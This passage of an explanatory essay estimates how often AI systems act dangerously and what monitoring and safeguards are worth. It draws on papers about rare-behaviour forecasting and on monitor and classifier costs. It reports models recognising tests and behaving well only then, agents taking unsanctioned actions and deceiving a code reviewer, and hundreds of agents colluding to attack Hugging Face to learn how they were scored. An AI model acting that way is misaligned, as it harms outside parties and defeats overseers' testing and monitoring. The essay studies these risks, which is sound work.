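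In the model, halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as preventing it, so a cheap measure that removes part of a risk may be worth funding even when full prevention is not. Some measures help against several dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck suggest that a policy against nuclear terrorism might also prevent bioterrorism, in which case planners should treat preventing both as one project.

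Their argument therefore has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American GDP. It matters far more for Jones's budget of 15.8% of GDP. If pandemics and nuclear war each justified a share that large on its own, the three budgets together would take nearly half of GDP, and the consumption given up for the last would hurt people far more than the consumption given up for the first.

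Other dangers can also change the value of preventing any one of them, but the direction of the effect differs between the two models. In Martin and Pindyck's example, society would pay 33% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, but 40% if there were also the threat of a second, because people would expect to be poorer and value each dollar more. In Jones's model, other threats to survival lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, because the people saved might die from something else. Jones expects this effect to be small if the other risks are small.

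## How often do AI systems behave dangerously, and how can one tell?

Bunn had to guess how often terrorists try to get a nuclear weapon, because such attempts are rare and secret. AI developers can run their systems as often as they like and record the results, but the rates of dangerous behavior that matter for a budget can be too low for ordinary testing to detect.

### Why 10,000 clean tests are not enough

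For an AI system in everyday use, the expected annual loss from dangerous behaviour is:

expected annual loss = uses per year × chance of a dangerous action per use × loss per action

Suppose people use a system ten million times a day, and each dangerous action costs $10,000 on average. If the system acts dangerously once in ten million uses, it does so once a day, which costs $3.65 million a year. If it acts dangerously three times in 10,000 uses, it does so 3,000 times a day, which costs about $11 billion a year.

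By the rule of three, a developer that sees no dangerous action in 10,000 tests can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. The yearly loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $11 billion. Lowering the upper limit to one dangerous action a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 11 billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day. (Their lead author is Erik Jones of the AI company Anthropic, not the economist Jones who modelled spending on extinction risk.)

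Testers also tend to ask each question only once or a few times, although language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the team sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the model that did best, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

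The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model may recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass any number of tests and still behave dangerously in use.

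### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. A query with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never produce the behaviour in a test. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can work out how likely a particular response is without waiting for it to appear.

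The team found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases. To forecast it, they convert each query's probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to them:

log(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b

Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that only 1 in n queries exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives:

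highest score among n queries ≈ −(log n + b) ÷ a

The slope a is negative, so the highest score rises with n. In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. In the table's invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour | Source |
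|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.8, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who saw no dangerous response to 1,000 queries could forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a dangerous response about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour, giving instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances and choosing the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or self-copying. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. For the multiple-choice questions, they varied the background instructions that tell the model what role to play, such as a health assistant. The table converts their average errors into multiples and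 compares them with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that any query produces a given harmful text | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful text, forecast from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |
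| Share of background instructions that lead to a misaligned answer | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was fiftyfold, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those based on the bell curve. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low makes a dangerous model look safe.

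A fiftyfold error would still make it hard to set a budget. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to its answers. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, whereas going from 1,000 tests to one day of ten million uses is a 10,000-fold jump. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales but lacked the resources to check.

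### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

That method requires an accurate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many ways. Counting harmful answers avoids this problem, but takes a huge number of samples if such answers are rare.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using an unsafe version of the model. They adjust its internal activity so that harmful answers become common, draw answers from this version, and give each harmful answer a weight to correct for having made it more likely. This technique is called importance sampling:

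chance of harm ≈ sum of weights of harmful answers ÷ number of answers

weight = chance of that answer from the real model ÷ chance of it from the unsafe model

For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives the same answer half the time. The weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the researchers would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful answer.

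Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their results generally matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples. They then had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For the model Phi-4, rewording one request for hateful material raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

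The method requires access to the model's internals, which usually only its developer has. It also relies on an AI judge to detect harm, and the team warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge misses. If the unsafe version hardly ever fails in the way the real model does, a modest sample will usually give too low an estimate. The team tested only small models that answered single questions without written reasoning, not systems that carry out long tasks.

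*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier applied importance sampling to rare inputs instead of rare answers. Wu and Hilton used three tiny models to estimate how often random text would make a model choose one particular next word. They established the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, with about four billion runs. With only about 65,000 runs per estimate, importance sampling did better than ordinary sampling. But the inputs were random strings of words, and they concede that developers could easily filter out a single dangerous word.

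They also tried extrapolating from patterns in the model's internal activity. This was less accurate, but it does not require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. It could eventually help with a model that behaves dangerously only after a cue no tester would guess, since importance sampling fails if nobody can find the cue.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues test a new model on questions people have really asked, rather than on questions written for the test. They take anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader labels each response, and the share showing a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, they apply the same grader to real conversations with it and compare the results with the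 forecast.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the results of using a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
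| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Praising or assisting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The team correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as its predecessor. But they underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The team attributes most of the 21-fold error to differences between their simulation and ChatGPT's real software. They calculate that without such differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

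Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the last one, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The team revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results.

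Most of this misbehaviour is far from catastrophic, and the researchers can measure it only because it is fairly common. Even extremism, the rarest category in the table, would occur 460 times a day if a system gave ten million responses a day. The team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 real conversations. They assumed their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, so they expected to find problems that occur in at least 1 in 35,000 responses. The audit could miss a slightly rarer problem that would still occur nearly 300 times a day at the same volume.

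Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing one is about 10%. They suggest combining their method with importance sampling, which means oversampling conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for it. Their graders also read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they may miss a model that conceals its intentions.

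Simulation is harder for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and using the internet. If an unreleased agent acts on real systems, the test may cause the harm its developer wants to forecast. The OpenAI team therefore had a second AI model simulate the results of each action, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Given the original session, the code and records of similar actions, the second model produced simulations that another AI model mistook for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

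### Working towards extreme outputs in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare output without access to a model's internals or to real conversations. They generate 1,000 random prompts from a small model's vocabulary and score how extreme the target model's responses are. They keep the most extreme tenth, create variations on those prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat the process with the new batch. Each completed stage is ten times as rare as the one before:

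chance of the extreme output ≈ 0.1^(completed stages) × share of the last batch that reaches it

For example, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments) in response to such a prompt. The longest tenth of the first batch exceeded 492 tokens. This cut-off rose to 1,022 at the second stage and 2,243 at the third, and 23% of the final batch reached 6,000. These 3,700 responses gave an estimate of 0.1^3 × 0.23, or about 1 in 4,300. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long.

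This study measured only overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but are not dangerous. Drawing the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. The method would also be hard to adapt to dangerous behaviour, because it needs responses that are partway to the extreme. A response of 3,000 tokens is halfway to 6,000, but a model that is close to sabotaging a task may look no different from one that is not.

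### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives some evidence of what agents do when they have real tools. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

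| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm from any of the actions.

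The conditions were very different from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

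The 8% is therefore not the rate at which agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use. If agents were used ten million times a day, an 8% rate would mean unsanctioned actions in about 800,000 of those uses, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

The figure is imprecise even for this exercise. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. But most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. The ten runs are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how often it happens.

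The count also depended on AISI searching for cases. It began investigating after general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and it found the other cases by reviewing all the runs. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour. Until it finishes, the lack of reported incidents in those tests is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Copies that fail together

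The formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe assumes that adversaries act independently, so it fits copies of one AI model poorly. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A situation that leads one copy to act dangerously will probably have a similar effect on the others.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of acting dangerously in a given year.

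| | Independent copies | Copies that always act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that act dangerously | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | Practically zero | 0.1% |

If every dangerous copy does the same amount of harm, the expected loss is the same in both columns. If one copy could cause the whole catastrophe alone, the company is much safer with copies that act alike. Copies that act alike are more dangerous if many of them together could do something that a few could not, such as overwhelm the staff who monitor them.

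Correlation also makes tests less informative. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests in each of 100 situations, and the results within a situation tend to agree. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for this:

effective number of tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (tests per situation − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 tests are worth only about 198 independent ones. If no test failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be roughly 1.5% instead of 0.03%, or about 150,000 dangerous actions a day instead of 3,000. Testing more situations would help much more than repeating the same ones.

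A change to a model's instructions or software can also affect every copy at once. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, which they say may be partly due to changes in the model's instructions.

The clearest case of many copies failing together is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated from one another. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

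Independent agents with a small chance of misbehaving would not produce this result. If each had a 10% chance of joining, about 120 would join on average, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. If each had a 58% chance, 700 would be typical, but testing five agents in the same circumstances would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem.

Shared weights could explain this, but so could the messages, since agents may have followed those who had already joined. One cannot distinguish the two explanations from the numbers alone. About 500 agents did not join, so copies of a model do not always act alike. But different models may not be independent, since models from two developers took unsanctioned actions in the British exercise.

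### One adversary or 700?

In his model of nuclear terrorism, Bunn counts the groups that might seek a bomb, not their members, because the members of a group plan an attack together. Agents that share weights, exchange messages and attack the same target resemble one group more than 700 separate plotters, so counting them as one adversary gives a more accurate estimate of how often such attacks will happen. The number of agents still matters for estimating the damage, because 700 agents can try more approaches at once than one can.

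Suppose a model's agents have a 2% chance each year of attacking an outside organisation, and that in an attack 700 of them would take part, each causing $1 million of damage. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × 700 × $1 million, or $14 million. An analyst who treated the agents as 700 independent adversaries, each with a 2% chance of attacking, would calculate the same expected loss, but would expect about 14 small attacks a year instead of one large attack every 50 years.

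If the 700 agents were independent, ten years without an attack would be almost impossible under the 2% estimate, so the analyst would conclude that the estimate was far too high. If they act as one, the same estimate gives an 82% chance of ten years without an attack, so that record would be only weak evidence against it.

The opposite mistake is to count one adversary and assume it can do only as much damage as one agent. This would give an expected annual loss of $20,000, which is 700 times too low. The choice of count also changes the per-adversary ratio 700-fold, although the danger is the same.

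## Deciding what to spend on guarding against rare AI behaviours

The counterpart of the per-adversary ratio in AI safety is the amount a developer spends for each dangerous action it catches. Almost everything an AI system does is harmless, so this amount will be high if the developer checks all of it. Judging whether the spending is worthwhile requires comparing it with the loss that each catch averts. A critic who leaves out that comparison can make the spending sound as wasteful as $1 billion a year per al-Qaeda member.

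### The cost of catching one dangerous action

Suppose an AI system takes ten million actions a day, and ten of them are dangerous. An automated monitor flags nine of the ten and raises 10,000 false alarms. Staff review every flagged action at a cost of $5 each. The 10,009 reviews cost about $50,000 a day, or about $5,600 for each dangerous action caught.

This monitor is fairly accurate, since it catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Even so, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is genuine, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. The cost per catch depends on all three rates:

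cost per catch ≈ cost per review × (1 + false-alarm rate ÷ (catch rate × share of actions that are dangerous))

Now suppose one dangerous action in 1,000 causes a $100 million loss and the rest do no harm. The expected loss per dangerous action is $100,000. If reviewers stop each flagged action in time, the developer pays $5,600 per dangerous action to avert that expected loss, and the expected saving after the monitor's costs is about $850,000 a day. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

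| Change | Cost per catch | Loss averted per catch | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,600 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The rare large loss is $1 million, not $100 million | $5,600 | $1,000 | No |
| The monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions | $278,000 | $100,000 | No |
| The monitor catches 10% of dangerous actions | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The monitor catches 1% of dangerous actions | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |
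| A dangerous action happens once every ten days | $556,000 | $100,000 | No |

If only one assumption changes, the monitor breaks even at a loss of $5.6 million, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, a catch rate of 5%, or one dangerous action about every two days. The frequency of dangerous actions is the hardest of these for a developer to estimate. After ten thousand clean tests, a developer still cannot tell whether to expect ten dangerous actions a day or one every ten days. The monitor is an excellent purchase at the higher rate but loses money at the lower one.

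The developer could also make the monitor more sensitive. Suppose this would catch the tenth dangerous action but raise the number of false alarms to 100,000. The developer should keep the original setting, because the extra catch would cost $450,000 a day and avert only $100,000 of harm. The average cost per catch would still look like good value, at about $50,000, because it spreads the extra cost over all ten catches.

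### Adversaries that a developer can retrain

Much of the reasoning about human adversaries also applies to AI systems. The worst cases account for most of the expected loss, and a successful defence makes the ratio of spending to harm look worse. Like a strategic attacker, an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching.

However, a developer that catches one dangerous action can look for its cause and may be able to correct every copy of the model at once. It can also withdraw the model from service. A government has no such control over a terrorist group. Suppose that after a week of monitoring, retraining cuts the number of dangerous actions from ten a day to one. The retraining averts $900,000 in losses a day, as much as the monitor did, and it would not have happened without the monitor's first few catches. A catch can therefore be worth much more than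 the loss from that one action.

After the retraining, the monitor catches 0.9 dangerous actions a day at about $56,000 each. The cost per catch has risen tenfold because the monitoring succeeded in making dangerous actions rarer. The monitor is still worth its cost, but it would not be if retraining had cut the rate to one dangerous action every ten days.

It is hard to know how well the retraining worked, because the model may now behave well mainly in situations it recognises as tests. Monitoring real use gives the developer evidence that testing cannot provide. This evidence has some value even when the actions the monitor catches are not enough to justify its cost, though the developer may be able to get most of the evidence by reviewing a sample of the flagged actions.

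The similarity between copies can also work against the developer. A monitor with a 90% catch rate might catch nine out of ten cases of every kind of dangerous behaviour, or it might catch every case of nine kinds and none of the tenth. If the monitor misses one kind entirely, it will miss that kind in every copy, and the developer will have no caught cases to learn from.

Withdrawing a model limits the damage but disrupts everyone who depends on it. Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot recall every copy, and the situation is closer to the spread of a dangerous technology.

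### What misuse classifiers cost

The best published figures on how much screening adds to running costs and refusals come from Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which check conversations for dangerous requests and answers, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The technical paper of the same name (2025) describes an improved version that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

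Costs have since fallen sharply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four of the company's systems. They measured resistance to misuse by paying people to look for serious weaknesses.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Refusals per 100,000 real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
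| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Same, with an almost free first check | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the previous system's cost, not of the cost of running the AI model. If the previous system added about 24% to the model's running cost, the newest one adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the previous system in the comparison may not have cost exactly the same as the one in the 2025 paper.

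Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier less often. When every conversation gets a cheap check and only some get a second one, the cost is:

total cost = cost of first check + share sent on × cost of second check

In the third system, the first check costs about a third as much as the second, better classifier and sends it about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. In the newest system, the first check costs almost nothing and sends on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, or about an eighth of the third system's.

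The first check takes so little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made to write its answer. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a check takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic had earlier reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a similar method added only one layer's worth of computing, while using a separate small model as a filter added about 25% to running costs.

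The evidence is stronger for lower costs than for better protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. If it were only as robust as the previous generation, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper contrasts the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in the paper's direct comparison the previous system's rate was 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the newest one.

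In the invented example, suppose each action costs ten cents to run, so the service costs $1 million a day. A monitor that adds 23.7% to this bill raises the total cost per catch from $5,600 to about $32,000. One that adds 0.8% raises it to about $6,500. Either monitor is worth buying if a catch prevents $100,000 of harm, but only the cheaper one is worth buying if a catch prevents $20,000 of harm.

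These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they cover people who misuse a model to get information about weapons. They do not show that equally cheap screening would catch a model that takes dangerous actions on its own initiative. Such actions may look quite different, and developers have fewer real examples to build a classifier from.

### Spending more on the actions that matter most

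A developer can also spend heavily on the few actions that could do serious damage, such as changing a bank's payment system or deleting a hospital's records. The extra money might pay for a slower and more reliable model, or for an expert to approve the action. If 0.1% of actions cost a hundred times as much as usual and the rest cost the same, the total cost is:

(0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 100) = 1.099

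Taking extra care with only a few actions raises the bill by about 10%. Doing so for every action would make the bill a hundred times as large. If only a few actions need that care, the objection that careful AI is too expensive to compete is much weaker.

Whether the 10% is well spent depends on which actions the developer chooses to cover. In the example, the 10% comes to $99,000 a day. Without protection, the ten dangerous actions cause an expected loss of $1 million a day. Suppose the extra care removes 80% of the risk in the actions it covers.

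| Share of the expected loss that comes from the chosen 0.1% | Loss averted per day | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $720,000 | Gain of $621,000 |
| 12.4% | $99,000 | None |
| 0.1%, as if chosen at random | $800 | Loss of $98,200 |

The developer breaks even if it finds about an eighth of the risk, but it needs some way to recognise high-stakes actions in advance. It also has to consider whether someone who wants to cause harm could use actions outside the protected group, just as an attacker may turn from a guarded building to an unguarded one.

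### Limits on access, better training and recovery

Limits on access can make high-stakes actions easier to identify. If only one carefully supervised system can move a company's money, no other system's mistakes can empty its accounts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting where organisations deploy AI, which tools it can use and what permissions it has, particularly when the stakes are high. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds limits on speed. A purchasing agent that can place only a few orders an hour cannot accidentally place thousands before somebody notices.

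Limits like these cost little to install, but they also stop some useful work. The loss is greatest when a developer or government restricts who may use a capable model at all. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that such restrictions impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and become less practical as more developers can build advanced systems. They recommend combining restrictions with measures that reduce the harm from capabilities that still spread.

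Prevention in training differs because the developer pays for it once and the benefit grows with use. If $100 million of extra training halves the number of dangerous actions in the example, it averts $500,000 of harm a day and pays for itself in 200 days. If people used the model a hundredth as much, that would take almost 55 years. Few models stay in service that long, so the developer of a little-used model would need to apply what it learned to later models to recover the cost.

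Recovery measures, such as backups, manual alternatives and a practised shutdown procedure, can turn a $100 million accident into a much smaller one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) discusses this work at the national level. Recovery helps little against what *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls strict loss of control, which is permanent by definition.

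The benefits of these measures overlap, so a developer cannot add them up. On its own, a recovery plan that halves every loss would avert $500,000 a day in the example. But if the monitor already stops 90% of dangerous actions, the remaining expected loss is $100,000 a day, and the recovery plan averts only $50,000. A plan that costs $200,000 a day would therefore be worth buying only if the monitor were not in place.

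### Jackson's case for resilience

Jackson argues that "prevention alone is not enough". He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. AI agents act quickly, and companies are connecting them to systems that already fit this description. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

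He presents resilience as a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. A country or company's net benefit from AI is its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In his example, a runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner of the race to build it, but eventually overtakes the winner because its costs from AI incidents are 5% lower.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and incident costs of 90, for a net gain of 10. The runner-up starts five years later with incident costs 5% lower, at 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year and overtakes the winner about 16 years after the winner began. But if incidents cost the winner only 10 a year, the 5% saving is worth only 0.5 a year, and the runner-up needs about 900 years to catch up. The competitive case for resilience is therefore strong only if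 AI incidents cancel out most of the benefits. In either case, the saving must also exceed the cost of the resilience.

Jackson sets aside human extinction and other extreme outcomes, so his argument concerns frequent, moderately expensive incidents more than rare catastrophes. Some of his measures could help with both. Preparing for an epidemic, for example, is useful whether the disease is natural or someone made it with the help of AI, and it does not depend on establishing who caused the outbreak.

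### RAND's break-even question

RAND has also applied break-even reasoning to AI. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a web page listing some of its research, describes an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. The description fits a 2025 report by Jackson and David Frelinger. Jackson says the two used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

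In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, one of the cyber incidents Jackson discusses, crashed computers around the world at an estimated cost of about $13 billion. The reviews in the invented example cost about $18 million a year. To cover that cost, the monitor would have to prevent 18 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, one $100 million incident every five or six years, or one incident on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure every 700 years.

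Few people would object to paying for protection needed once in 700 years, but a developer still has to show that its monitor could prevent such an incident. A monitor built to catch requests for weapons information, for example, would probably do nothing about a faulty software update.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

Developers' decisions are also evidence of the losses they fear. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, states that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

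A longer interruption followed in September, when OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved the use of tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent contacting an outside chatbot during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

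Anthropic also accepted delays. Its August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

If a company pauses work only to reduce a risk, and weighs costs against benefits, its choice implies a minimum for the loss it fears:

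smallest loss that justifies the pause = cost of the pause ÷ fall in the chance of the loss

A pause that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost at least $100 billion. If the pause lowers the chance by 50 points, the disaster would need to cost only $2 billion. After several incidents in one summer, another may have seemed quite likely, so OpenAI could have had good reason to pause without expecting a catastrophe.

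The calculation also depends on whether a pause reduces a risk or only postpones it. If releasing a model creates an expected loss of $10 billion a year, a two-week delay avoids about $400 million. If the developer uses those two weeks to make a change that halves the risk, the change avoids $5 billion in every later year. The safeguards that OpenAI wanted before it resumed training therefore matter more than the length of the pause.

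The implied losses are hard to estimate because companies have other motives. A pause can reassure customers and regulators, and a company might shelve an agent that exceeds its authority because businesses would not want to buy it. The reassignment at Anthropic is even weaker evidence. If each of the 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, the company is spending $150 million, but reliability and privacy are worth paying for even if no AI system ever does anything dangerous.

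A company's choices also mainly reflect the losses it would bear itself. If a developer would pay for only 10% of the damage from a disaster, it will accept a pause that costs it $1 billion only if the pause averts at least $10 billion in total expected damage. It will reject a pause that would avert $5 billion, even though society would gain from it. The companies' decisions in 2026 may therefore understate the losses they thought possible.

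### Are these costs excessive, and who should pay them?

Some critics think that fear of extreme outcomes leads to harmful precautions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligent AI would be hard to control will make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with efforts to reduce uncertainty.

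This is a serious objection to long pauses and broad restrictions, because people lose every useful thing they would have done with the delayed systems. It is a weak objection to a classifier that adds about 1% to running costs, or to backups that would be useful after any computer failure. It also doesn't settle what a developer should do when its own systems have recently attacked outsiders, since ordinary technologies have recalls and shutdowns too. A narrower precaution may sacrifice fewer benefits than a general pause, but the developer has to know which actions are dangerous before it can restrict only those.

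A pause may also achieve less if customers move to a competitor. Suppose it averts $1 billion of expected loss from one developer's systems, but customers take 40% of the risky work to a rival whose systems are just as dangerous. The pause then reduces total expected loss by only $600 million. The careful developer bears the whole cost of the pause while its rival gains business, which is a reason for common rules instead of voluntary restraint.

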